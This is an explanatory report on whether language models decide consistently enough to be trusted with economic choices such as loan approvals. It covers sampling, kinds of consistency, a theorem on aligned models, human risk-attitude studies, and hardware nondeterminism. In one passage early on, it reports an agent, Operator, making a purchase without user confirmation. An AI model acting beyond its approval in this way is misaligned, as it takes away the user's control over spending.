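# Consistency of language models as a condition for using them in economic decisions

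## How a language model makes an economic decision, and five things "consistent" can mean

A language model is a computer program that continues a text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing and then adjust it to follow instructions, so it usually continues a question with an answer. When the question is whether to grant a loan, which fund to buy or whether to refund a customer, the answer is an economic decision, or advice that someone may act on. Consistency is, roughly, how far a model makes similar decisions in similar cases. Some researchers treat it as a condition for handing decisions over to a model. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) call consistency and predictability prerequisites for open-ended use. Whether they are right depends on what "consistent" means, and the word covers at least five properties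 that a model can have or lack separately.

Models already do much of this work. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) lists negotiating for clients, preparing the information that settles lending decisions, and advising households on saving and investing. Banks increasingly run models as agents, which use tools over several steps, for example to look up an account, issue a refund or place an order. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at the Singaporean bank DBS draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees, and that 20,000 employees of the American bank BNY are building agents on an in-house platform.

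Agents vary widely in how much they do without approval. Hsu and colleagues propose five tiers. In the middle tier, a loan-origination agent pulls credit records, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses before each entry into the bank's systems. In the top tier, software enforces fixed limits and nobody approves individual decisions, as in card-fraud checks that accept or decline a payment within milliseconds. Approval steps can also fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

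In all these cases, evaluators should examine the deployment, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and surroundings in actual use. Hsu and colleagues point out that the same product poses different risks in a test environment with read-only access and in a setting with live credentials, so a good result in the first may not hold in the second.

### From a prompt to a decision

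The text that goes into a model is the prompt. The model splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In Buchanan and Foster's notation:

P(i | x, τ) = exp(u_i(x) / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j(x) / τ)

Here x is the prompt, u_i(x) is the score of token i, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

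Temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose a model must answer a loan file with "approve" or "decline", all other words have negligible probability, and "approve" scores one point higher. The model approves with a probability of 73 percent at temperature 1, 88 percent at 0.5, and 62 percent at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring word approaches 100 percent, however small the difference in scores.

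Each answer is therefore a single draw from the distribution. A user who asks this model once at temperature 1 has a 27 percent chance of seeing "decline" and may assume the model would always give that answer. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can get the whole distribution from the scores in one pass. With other models, they usually have to ask many times and count the answers. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), a benchmark that uses simple strategic games, estimates a model's distribution as the share of repeated queries that end in each action.

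Economists know the formula well. Buchanan and Foster show that it matches, exactly, the random utility model that Daniel McFadden introduced in the 1970s to describe human choice. In that theory each option has a steady value plus a random shock, and the chooser takes whichever option has the highest total. For a language model the score is the steady part and temperature sets the size of the shock:

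U_i = u_i + τε_i

An economist has to infer the steady part from people's choices, but can inspect it directly in an open-weight model. None of this makes the scores sensible or stable, since they can change when the prompt changes.

Buchanan and Foster worked with models that answer in a single token. Many recent models first write a long chain of reasoning. Every token in that chain is also a draw, so the final "approve" comes after hundreds of draws, and no single set of scores gives its probability.

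The user also cannot always choose the temperature. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, found default settings of 1 for GPT-4o, 0.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3. Of the twelve published experiments they reviewed, three set it to 0 and five to 1, which makes their results hard to compare on any question about randomness. The setting is disappearing from newer models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says that requests with reasoning switched on must omit temperature, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra. According to the AWS reference page *Claude Fable 5*, that Anthropic model, from June 2026, accepts only a temperature of 1.0. Anthropic warns in its documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero. This variation comes partly from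 the arithmetic of the machines that run the model.

### One loan application

Suppose a self-employed electrician asks a bank for a $15,000 loan to buy a van. The file shows an income of $48,000 a year, debt payments that take up 35 percent of that income, and one late payment in the past five years. It also contains a cheerful page about learning the trade from a grandmother. A model receives the file and must answer "approve" or "decline".

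Payoff-relevant features are facts about a case that should affect the decision. Income, debts and payment record are payoff-relevant here because they bear on whether the bank gets its money back. The grandmother, the cheerful tone and the order of the pages are payoff-irrelevant. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, also illustrate the distinction with a loan application, and they build a formal argument on it. They write a case as e = (x, z), where x is everything that enters the evaluator's payoff and z is the rest. If there is exactly one best way of acting for every x, a model that always acts in the best way must act the same in any two cases that share the same x. Under the same assumption, if a model's behaviour changes with z while x stays the same, at least one of the two behaviours is worse for the evaluator than the best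 one available.

In this argument, a "way of acting" is a probability distribution over actions. The argument therefore counts against a model whose approval rate changes with the tone of the electrician's letter, but not, by itself, against one whose decisions vary from run to run while its approval rate stays fixed.

Both assumptions can be hard to satisfy with real files. The best action may not be unique. If approving and declining are worth the same to the bank, a change of wording that changes the answer costs the bank nothing, though it may matter to the electrician. Someone also has to sort the features beforehand. A paragraph about a hospital stay looks like biography, but it belongs in x if it explains the late payment.

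### Risk attitude

Two sensible lenders can agree on every relevant fact and still reach different decisions about the electrician because they have different attitudes to risk. Consider a gamble that pays 20 dollars or 0 with equal chance. Its expected value, the average payout over many plays, is ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10 dollars. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a decision-maker values as much as the gamble. Someone whose certainty equivalent is 8 dollars is risk-averse and gives up 2 dollars of average payout to avoid the uncertainty. Someone whose certainty equivalent is 10 dollars is risk-neutral, and someone with a higher one is risk-seeking.

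The loan is a gamble of the same sort. Suppose the bank earns 2,000 dollars if the electrician repays, loses 9,000 if he or she defaults, and puts the chance of default at 10 percent. The expected value of lending is 0.9 × 2,000 − 0.1 × 9,000 = 900 dollars. A risk-neutral bank lends, a sufficiently risk-averse one declines, and neither has made a reasoning error. Buchanan and Foster conclude that when a choice depends on preference, a model can reason well and still choose in ways that reveal no stable preference.

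To measure the attitude to risk, they value each option as V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return, R is the average of the squared return, and β measures risk aversion. At β = 0, only expected value counts. In the 20-or-nothing gamble, μ is 10 and R is 200. A certainty equivalent of 8 means that a sure 8 has the same value as the gamble, so 8 − 64β = 10 − 200β, which gives β = 1/68.

Their sample prompt asks for a choice between two portfolios. Portfolio A has an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation (spread around the average) of 10 percent; portfolio B has 12 percent and 20 percent. R is the squared standard deviation plus the squared mean, so with returns as decimals it is 0.0125 for A and 0.0544 for B. The two portfolios are equally attractive at β = 0.07 / 0.0419, or about 1.67, and a chooser with a lower β takes the riskier B. (This figure can't be compared with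 1/68, because β depends on the units.) Even without noise, one answer would show only whether a model's β is above or below 1.67, so such experiments need many menus.

Risk attitude is how willing a decision-maker is to accept uncertainty, given how risky it believes the situation to be. A model that declines the electrician may have put the chance of default at 30 percent, or it may have put it at 10 percent and declined anyway. Better information might change the decision in the first case but not in the second. Sun and colleagues separate perceived risk from willingness to accept it by asking for a risk rating from 0 to 100, recording the decision, and fitting a curve that relates the two. "Believe" and "prefer" are shorthand here for regularities in a model's output. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) use the same vocabulary in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a staff paper from the US Federal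 Reserve, but add that models do not actually want anything.

### Five properties

*Repeatability* means giving the same decision when the bank submits the identical file again. A model can lack repeatability even if the wording of the file doesn't affect how often it approves an applicant. For example, a model that approves the electrician 60 times in 100 under every wording will give two different answers in 48 percent of paired runs (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

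A model has *invariance to description* if it gives the same decision when only the wording, order or framing of the case changes. A model that always approves an application when the income comes first in the file, and always declines it when the late payment comes first, is perfectly repeatable but lacks this invariance. To detect this fault, testers have to compare approval rates across versions of the file, because a single pair of conflicting answers may be due to chance.

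Several choices are *coherent* if one stable ranking of outcomes could explain them all. For example, a model offered two options at a time for the electrician might pick a loan of 15,000 dollars at 9 percent interest over a loan of 10,000 dollars at 8 percent, the smaller loan over declining, and declining over the larger loan. No ranking can explain all three choices, even if the model repeats them in every run and under every wording.

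*Carry-over* means that the model's disposition stays the same when the domain, the stakes or the person affected changes. A model would lack carry-over if it handled every loan file with the same coherent caution but, as an investment adviser, put the electrician's retirement savings into the most volatile fund on the list.

*Predictability* is how well an overseer who has seen a model's tests can forecast what the model will do in use. Suppose a model follows one fixed rule and declines a loan whenever the applicant's debt payments exceed 40 percent of income. If no test file went above 38 percent, the bank's risk officer will expect an approval at 41 percent and be wrong, even though the model has the other four properties in full. The reverse can happen in close cases, where the model's answers vary but the officer may still know the approval rate, though not the next answer.

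### The same words in other hands

The rest of this report uses these five terms as defined above, even where a study uses different names, because the literature has no common usage. "Consistency" is the most confusing term. Rabanser and colleagues use it for repeated runs under identical conditions. Cook and colleagues tie it to the axioms of economic choice, so their term corresponds to coherence here. Sun and colleagues use "intra-task consistency" to mean that repeated trials of one task produce similar risk ratings and that similar ratings lead to similar decisions. Their "cross-domain stability" means that models keep the same order, from most to least cautious, across tasks. This is weaker than carry-over, because the order could stay the same even if every model became less cautious in finance.

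Papers also use "robustness" in different senses. In *Same Game, Different Story* it is close to invariance to description, since the payoffs stay fixed while the story around them changes. Rabanser and colleagues instead compare an agent's success rate before and after a disturbance such as a tool failure or a rephrased instruction. An agent could score perfectly on their measure while succeeding on different cases under each phrasing. Dong and colleagues prefer the term "behavioral portability" and test whether a simple description of a model's behaviour, fitted on some framings, still predicts its choices under another. This overlaps considerably with predictability, but Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" to mean how well an agent's stated confidence matches its record of success.

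"Coherent" is also used broadly. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses it to include the ability to ignore details of wording that do not affect the choice. Wang and colleagues use "rationality" for coherence in the narrower sense, which they score by how closely a single utility function could account for a series of budget decisions. "Reliability" varies most in meaning. Rabanser and colleagues compute it as an average of their consistency, robustness and predictability scores, while Hsu and colleagues use it to mean assurance that an agent stays within its intended bounds. An agent that always respected its lending limit could satisfy Hsu and colleagues' definition even if it approved the electrician on Monday and declined the identical file on Tuesday.

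## The argument that consistency must come before delegation

Economists call someone who hands a decision to another party, and then lives with the results, a principal. A bank is the principal when it lets a model decide loan files. The case for demanding consistency before delegation has three premises:

1. A principal can test a model on only finitely many cases.
2. Tests justify delegation only if the model's behaviour in them carries over to untested cases.
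3. Behaviour carries over only if the model is consistent.

If all three are true, even excellent test results give the bank no good reason to delegate to an inconsistent model.

Testing cannot realistically cover every case a deployed model will meet. Suppose a loan file has five payoff-relevant features with ten possible values each, and each set of values can be written up in 40 ways. That makes 100,000 combinations of facts and 4 million different files, and real files vary in many more ways. Sun and colleagues call the range of consequential situations that deployed systems meet "effectively unbounded" and list this as a limitation of their study, which used three tasks.

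Dong and colleagues compare delegation to a model with an incomplete contract, an idea they take from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018). A contract is incomplete when it leaves gaps because the parties cannot foresee or describe every circumstance. A bank's instruction to approve sound loans, for example, doesn't settle what to do about an applicant whose only bad year followed a flood. The model has to fill the gap, and the delegation succeeds only if it does so the way the bank wanted. When the delegate is a person, law and custom fill many of the gaps. A new loan officer knows not to take bribes even if the contract never mentions them. On this view, consistency is only part of what the bank needs, because a model could fill every gap the same way and be wrong each time.

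Sun and colleagues argue that society lets clinicians and financial advisers make decisions partly because human behaviour is stable, so that someone who is cautious in one area tends to be cautious in others. They write that this stability makes human judgment "delegable, auditable, and integrable into institutional workflows", and they look for the same property in models. They conclude that a structured, domain-general risk attitude is a necessary condition for matching a model's style to its job, which is a narrower claim than the word "prerequisite" suggests. A firm that wants a cautious model for lending and a bolder one for start-up investing needs to know that "cautious" describes the model in general, and not only its answers on one test. A firm that tests each model on the job it will do needs less evidence that the model behaves consistently across domains.

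### A theorem about aligned models

Dong and colleagues formalize part of the argument, using their division of a case into payoff-relevant features x and remaining features z. They assume that the evaluator's payoff depends only on x, and that each x has exactly one best distribution over actions, B(x). They call a model aligned with its evaluator on a set of cases if its chosen distribution maximizes the evaluator's expected payoff in every case.

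Write π(x, z) for the distribution that the model chooses. Dong and colleagues prove that an aligned model must satisfy

π(x, z₁) = π(x, z₂) = B(x)

for any two descriptions z₁ and z₂ of the same facts. The proof is short. An aligned model chooses from the set of best distributions, that set has one member, and the member depends on x alone, so z has nothing left to influence. The theorem does not ask the model to treat everyone alike. Its decisions may change as much as they like with income or debts.

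If a model is free to choose any probabilities, the assumption of a single best distribution implies that an aligned model must be repeatable as well as invariant to description. Expected payoff is an average over actions, so a mixture of approving and declining can never beat the better of the two, and a unique optimum must be one action taken with certainty. A random policy can be the unique optimum only if something rules certainty out, such as a fixed temperature that leaves each answer at least a 5 percent chance. The best available policy for a sound file would then be to approve it with 95 percent probability under every wording.

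A corollary states when test results transfer. Suppose the bank tests the model on files that branch staff have written, and sums up the results in a rule: the model approves when debt payments are below 40 percent of income. The rule mispredicts 4 percent of decisions. If the model's approval rate depends on x alone, the rule will also mispredict 4 percent of decisions on files that applicants write themselves, provided that the two batches contain the same mix of incomes, debts and payment records. In symbols,

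E_tests[ℓ(h(x), r(x), x)] = E_use[ℓ(h(x), r(x), x)]

where h is the bank's rule, r(x) is the model's actual behaviour at x, and ℓ is whatever measure of loss the bank prefers. Both sides average the same function of x over the same distribution of x, so they must be equal.

The condition about the mix is a serious restriction. In a recession more applicants arrive with high debts, and the rule could then fail far more often than 4 percent of the time, even if the model ignores wording completely. In the example above, invariance to description reduces the bank's problem from 4 million files to 100,000 combinations of facts. To extend its results from the combinations it tested to the others, the bank needs another regularity, such as approval rates that fall smoothly as debts rise.

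Other kinds of consistency help with other differences between tests and use. Coherence lets a tester infer a ranking from some menus of options and use it to forecast choices from new menus. Carry-over lets the tester apply findings from one domain in another. The premise "behaviour carries over only if the model is consistent" can therefore mean several things, and which meaning matters depends on how the bank's tests differ from its daily business. If "consistent" means predictable, the premise is true almost by definition, which leaves nothing for the bank to test.

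The theorem also works in only one direction. If a rule that the bank fitted on some wordings predicts badly on another, and the assumptions hold, the model cannot be aligned on all of them, though the bank does not yet know which wording brings out the bad behaviour. Dong and colleagues found many such prediction failures in their experiments, which a later section covers. As they point out, a rule that predicts equally well on every wording does not prove that the model is aligned. The rule may be too crude to capture the effect of the wording, or the model may ignore the wording and use the facts badly.

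### When two options are equally good

The electrician's loan earns the bank 2,000 dollars if it is repaid and loses 9,000 if it defaults, so lending and declining have the same expected value when the default risk is 2 in 11, or about 18.2 percent. Any mixture of the two is then optimal, so the uniqueness assumption is false, and a model that approves such files only when the covering letter is cheerful costs the bank nothing on average.

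Dong and colleagues address this case in an appendix, where they define regret as the best achievable expected payoff minus the payoff the model achieves. Regret is zero for every optimal distribution, even if the model's choice among them varies with z, so a model can have zero regret without being invariant to description. To recover the theorem's conclusion, the evaluator has to add a tie-breaking rule that ignores z, such as declining whenever the two options are worth the same.

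In lending, approving and refusing a loan are rarely worth exactly the same to the bank, but they are often close. If the bank earns 2,000 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 9,000 on a default, a loan with an 18 percent default risk is worth 0.82 × 2,000 − 0.18 × 9,000 = 20 dollars. A change of wording that turns certain approval into certain refusal therefore costs the bank 20 dollars. At a 10 percent default risk, the same change costs 900 dollars, and a wording that lowers the approval rate from 100 to 60 percent costs an average of 360 dollars per file. A tester who counts only changed decisions will give the 20-dollar and 900-dollar reversals equal weight.

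Ties also show that some test results carry over without invariance. A rule that the bank fitted on plain letters will mispredict the model's answers to cheerful ones in tied cases. But if the bank's tests found no regret because the model always picked one of the best options, that finding can hold under every wording. A principal who cares only about money can delegate to such a model, but one who needs to predict its choices cannot rely on the same evidence.

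### Random samples and repeated errors

A more general reason to doubt that consistency is strictly necessary is that the bank can estimate the model's error rate without assuming anything about how the model decides. Suppose the bank draws 1,000 files at random from the applications it actually receives, and its experts judge 30 of the model's decisions to be wrong. The error rate for the whole stream is then between roughly 2 and 4 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If stories about grandmothers sway the model, the sample already includes the resulting errors in proportion to how often such stories occur. Dong and colleagues separate this kind of question, about new cases drawn from the same source, from their own question about new ways of presenting the same decision.

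The estimate holds only while the model and the stream of applications stay the same, which they rarely do in lending. Providers replace their models, and banks redesign their forms. Once applicants or brokers discover that a phrase wins approvals, they will also copy it, and the old sample will no longer represent the new applications. If the model responds only to income, debts and payment record, they can exploit little without committing fraud.

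Random samples are also weak evidence about rare disasters. If none of the 1,000 decisions is disastrous, the bank can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent, which still allows up to about 300 disasters in 100,000 loans. The bank needs either a far larger sample or a reason to think the model's behaviour follows a pattern to rule those out. Consistency therefore matters most to a principal who runs few tests or whose cases will change after testing.

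Consistency is never enough by itself. A model that declines every applicant is repeatable, invariant to description, coherent and easy to predict, but useless to a bank. Consistent errors are easier to correct, though. If a model always puts the chance of default five percentage points too high, the bank can discover this from past loans and adjust its threshold. No single adjustment would correct an error whose size depends on the tone of the applicant's letter. But a constant error affects every applicant of the same kind, and it doesn't average out over thousands of loans, as random errors partly do.

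### Do people have stable risk attitudes?

Sun and colleagues' comparison with clinicians and advisers depends on the claim that a person's willingness to take risks is much the same across different parts of life. Psychologists and economists have tested this claim extensively and found only partial support for it.

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. In 22 of the measures, people described their own attitudes. Eight recorded activities such as smoking and gambling, and nine came from tasks such as choosing between lotteries, most of them for real money. The researchers found a general factor, a single underlying score that accounts for part of the results on many measures. The factor was stable over time. Among 109 people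 who repeated everything six months later, their scores on this factor at the two times had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

This is good evidence for a lasting trait, but the trait had little connection with choices in the tasks. The general factor explained little or none of the variation in the tasks, and about 19 percent of the variation across all 39 measures. By comparison, the general factor of intelligence accounts for about 50 percent of the variation in mental tests. The correlation between tasks averaged only 0.08. When Frey and colleagues ranked the participants from boldest to most cautious on each task, the rankings agreed hardly more than random ones would.

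One possible explanation is that the sums at stake were too small for people to take seriously. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, avoided this problem by studying real decisions with substantial consequences. They examined the benefits that 12,752 American employees of the aluminium company Alcoa chose in 2004. Each employee selected a level of health, prescription-drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance, and divided contributions to a 401(k) retirement account among investments of different riskiness. The economists ranked the employees by the risk they accepted in each of these six domains and compared the rankings.

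The correlations averaged 0.19. The highest, 0.59, was between the two kinds of disability insurance. The lowest were between retirement investments and the insurance choices, and none of these exceeded about 0.06. A correlation of 0.06 means one ranking accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in the other. Sicker employees might buy more of every kind of insurance whatever their attitude to risk, but controlling for predicted and actual claims lowered the average only slightly.

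Einav and colleagues nevertheless read their results as support for the view that risk attitudes are fairly general across domains. An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as detailed demographic data did. In a simple economic model, just over 30 percent of employees made choices that a single risk attitude could explain in all six domains. Both methods were lenient because they compared employees' positions relative to their colleagues. The whole workforce could have been much more willing to take risks in one domain than in another without lowering either figure. Sun and colleagues' test of models across tasks is lenient in the same way, because it also compares rankings.

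A later paper, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), combined data from 579,114 people and 358 measures of risk preference and found an average correlation of 0.17 between measures. Noisy tests don't seem to be the main reason for this low figure. Although behavioural tasks had an estimated reliability of 0.25, against about 0.6 for self-reports, differences in reliability explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how well measures agreed. Bagaïni and colleagues question whether the measures capture one underlying thing.

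A general attitude also adds little to a forecast once more specific information is available. In *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026) surveyed 760 people about how often they took risks in daily life. General risk preference predicted the answers when it was the only predictor, but not once the analysis included impulsivity, sensation seeking and attitudes to particular kinds of risk. The data were self-reports from a single survey, so the study can't show which of these traits causes the others.

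The human evidence therefore undercuts the strong version of the argument. Banks have long delegated lending to people whose caution at work may reveal almost nothing about how they invest their pensions. Unless all that delegation was a mistake, consistency across distant domains cannot be a general requirement. Consistency within a job, or between closely related jobs, is a more plausible one, and the correlation of 0.59 between the two disability choices suggests that people have a fair amount of it. Models differ from loan officers in that a bank can use the same model for lending, investment advice and purchasing on the same day. If it wants to rely on the lending tests for all three jobs, it needs evidence that the model's behavior in lending carries over to the other two, which an employer would seldom need for a person. It can avoid needing that evidence by testing the model separately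 for each job.

### Equal treatment, audit and liability

Some reasons for wanting consistency concern fairness rather than forecasting. Suppose two electricians with the same income, debts and payment record apply for identical loans, and the model approves one and declines the other. If approving and declining are worth about the same to the bank, it loses little from the inconsistency. The declined applicant still has a complaint, since no relevant fact separates the two.

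The complaint is stronger when the model's decision depends on how applicants describe the same facts. A model that approves 60 percent of applicants with these facts, however they word them, gives both electricians the same chance, as a lottery would. Some people will object to lotteries for loans, but nobody starts at a disadvantage. A model that approves 80 percent of fluent letters and 40 percent of clumsy ones halves the chances of people who write badly, perhaps because they are writing in a second language. A bank could find this wrong even if it didn't affect profits.

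The need for audits is another reason to require consistency before delegation. An auditor who doubts a refusal can submit the file again, but if the model's answers vary between identical runs, an approval does not show that the bank misreported the first answer or that the first answer was wrong. A stored prompt and output establish what happened, but not why. If the model's stated reason for refusing was high debt, and it approves the same debt when the pages come in a different order, the stated reason is incomplete at best. To find that out, the auditor has to run several versions of the file many times.

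When a bank uses a model to make a decision that causes harm, the parties to a dispute may ask whether the bank could have foreseen the harm. This is easier to answer if the model follows a fixed rule, since anyone who tested the rule could have predicted the result. If the model is erratic, the bank can present each failure as an accident. But a bank that knows its model errs in 3 percent of cases can foresee the total damage quite well, and an insurer can price it without knowing which customers will be harmed. A stable error rate therefore matters more than identical decisions for predicting and insuring total losses.

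These grounds are strong when a model decides about loans, refunds or insurance claims, because the people affected have an interest in fair treatment. They are much weaker when a purchasing model chooses between two suppliers of identical printer paper.

### Could human review take the place of consistency?

If a loan officer reads every file and decides independently, the model only gives advice, and the bank doesn't have to show that its tests carry over to new cases. But the bank also gives up much of the saving that made delegation attractive. Most banks will be tempted by a cheaper arrangement in which the officer looks at the model's recommendation and objects only if it seems wrong.

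That arrangement catches gross errors but is poorly suited to catching inconsistency, because the officer sees only one version of each file and one recommendation. In a close case either answer looks reasonable, so the officer will accept an approval for the cheerful letter and, a week later, a refusal for the plain one. To notice the inconsistency, the officer would have to see what the model recommends when the same facts are presented differently.

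A program can supply that information and use it to decide which files a person should review. Suppose it submits every file to the model three times and refers the file to an officer unless all three answers agree. If the model approves a file with a probability of 60 percent, the three answers agree 28 percent of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), so 72 percent of such files go to an officer. At an approval probability of 95 percent, about 14 percent do. Changing the order of the pages between runs would also expose some failures of invariance. The method does not catch consistent errors, because a model that always declines a certain kind of file that should be approved will return three matching refusals.

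Some decisions, such as card-fraud checks, must be made too quickly for review, but the bank can limit the damage instead. If software stops a refund agent from paying more than 50 dollars per refund or making more than 100 refunds a day, the bank cannot lose more than 5,000 dollars a day in refunds, however erratically the agent behaves. A bank that can afford that loss may reasonably delegate without knowing whether test results carry over to real use, so the second premise of the argument is false for decisions of this kind. The cap does not help a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses, however, and it gives the bank little protection on a 15,000-dollar van loan, where a single bad decision can cost 9,000 dollars.

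## The same case submitted twice

A bank that submits the electrician's unchanged file twice in one morning can get an approval and then a refusal. The most obvious cause is the random draw that picks each word. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw, so that the highest-scoring word always wins, but identical files often still get different answers because the scores themselves shift slightly between runs.

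### Why the scores shift

The shifts begin with rounding. A computer stores a model's numbers with a limited number of significant digits, a system called floating-point arithmetic, so the order in which it adds them can change the sum. For example, a machine that keeps three digits might add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and the first 4, it gets 1,004, rounds to 1,000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 analysis by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a list of eight numbers that can produce 102 different sums, depending on the order.

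Each score comes from sums with thousands of terms, so the order in which they are added matters. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the main reason this order changes between runs is not the common explanation, that the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU) finish their shares of the work in an unpredictable sequence. When it ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result was identical to the last bit.

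The order depends mostly on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. The programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their sums differently depending on the batch's size. The electrician's file may therefore get slightly different scores on a busy morning and a quiet night, although no information from other customers' requests enters the answer.

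Suppose "approve" scores 12.50 and "decline" 12.49. A rounding error of 0.02 in either score can reverse their order. At temperature zero, where there is no random draw, that changes certain approval to certain refusal. At temperature 1, the same error changes the probability of approval by only about half a percentage point, which is small compared with the variation from the random draw. Rounding is therefore mainly a problem in close cases at temperature zero.

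Longer answers give small differences more chances to matter. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City", and the rest of each answer built on that wording. A model that reasons for pages before it writes "approve" can diverge in the same way at any token. Most such differences are harmless, but some change the final answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 percent.

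### Counting the disagreements

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changes between two runs or two versions of the input. For a single file it follows from the approval probability p. Two independent runs disagree if the first approves and the second declines, which has probability p(1 − p), or if the reverse happens, which is equally likely. Hence

flip rate = 2p(1 − p)

If a model chooses between two answers and gives one of them with probability p, two independent runs on the same case will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A model that gives its usual answer nine times in ten will therefore contradict itself in 18 percent of pairs of runs. The rate is 2 percent at p = 0.99 and reaches its maximum of 50 percent at p = 0.5.

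The flip rate for a whole loan book is the average over its files, and the overall approval rate is not enough to calculate it. A model that approves 90 percent of applications might give every file a 90 percent chance of approval, which produces a flip rate of 18 percent. It might instead always approve the same nine files in ten and always decline the tenth, which produces a flip rate of zero.

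Inconsistency rates also depend on how many runs a study compares. *LLM4Trust* (2026), which tests models on judgments of trust, counts a case as inconsistent unless five runs all give the same output. At p = 0.9, 41 percent of cases are inconsistent by this rule (1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵), so the same model can have a rate of 18 percent with two runs and 41 percent with five. Other studies compare whole texts and count a moved comma the same as a reversed decision.

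### Are smaller models more repeatable?

In *LLM Output Drift*, a study of language models in finance, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), who work at IBM, gave five models three tasks: writing short client messages in a fixed format, turning questions into database queries, and answering questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature (0 or 0.2) 16 times, for a total of 480 runs, and counted two outputs as identical only if every character matched.

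At temperature zero, the two smallest models, Qwen2.5-7B and IBM's own Granite-3-8B, produced identical text every time. (The number before the B gives the parameters in billions.) Llama-3.3-70B did so on two tasks, but on the annual reports it was 75 percent consistent and Mistral-Medium-2505 was 56 percent consistent. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest, was only 12.5 percent consistent on every task. Khatchadourian and Franco concluded that consistency falls as models grow, and advised banks to use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work.

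The data can't show whether model size affects consistency. Only one large model was tested, and it differs from the small ones in maker, design and serving software as well as size. On database queries, its match rate rose from 12.5 to 31 percent when the temperature was raised. More random sampling should lower the match rate, but with only 16 runs the rise could be chance. Even 16 matches in 16 runs would be compatible with a true rate as low as 81 percent.

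Other experiments point to the serving software. After Thinking Machines Lab replaced the standard kernels with ones that always add numbers in the same order, a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer about Feynman all 1,000 times. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the raw scores that two small models produced for the same prompts in different batches. Under the standard settings of vLLM, a widely used serving program, the scores matched in 177 of 296 comparisons for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but in only 70 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, so the smaller model was less repeatable here.

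One later result fits what Khatchadourian and Franco would expect. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that the share of distinct outputs at temperature zero was about 24 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 9 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. But OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini, and the comparison again does not separate the effect of the model from that of its maker. A bank has better reason to choose a model because it controls the serving software than because the model is small.

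### Different chips, different people

Controlling the software includes choosing how precisely the machine computes. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept a model, its input records and its decision threshold fixed and changed only the computation. Their main language model was Qwen3-4B. For each of 204,204 public records on income, employment, Californian mortgage applications and hospital readmission, they compared the model's scores for two answer words and recorded a yes if the difference passed a preset threshold, so the decisions involved no random sampling.

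They used a very precise format, with 64 bits per number, as their standard and counted the decisions that changed under cheaper formats. "Strict 32-bit" keeps about seven decimal digits. TF32, a faster mode on Nvidia chips, rounds the numbers going into each multiplication to about three digits. The 16-bit and 8-bit formats are even less precise and are common in commercial use. The costs are for one H100, a data-centre GPU.

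| Configuration | Decisions changed, of 204,204 | Cost per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit | 0 | $42.49 |
| TF32 | 41 | $9.81 |
| 16-bit, served with vLLM | 448 | $12.93 |
| 8-bit, served with vLLM | 3,654 | $12.40 |

Strict 32-bit arithmetic also changed nothing on two other GPUs. TF32 changed 41 decisions on the H100 and 39 on an RTX 4090, a consumer chip, but only about 22 people were in both groups. For the other 36 or so, whether the decision changed depended on the chip. All the decisions TF32 changed were close. The 8-bit configuration changed 1,789 of the 69,370 mortgage decisions, or 2.6 percent, including some that had not been close. Zhang and Chu caution that the 16-bit and 8-bit configurations differ in software as well as arithmetic, so rounding alone may not explain those changes.

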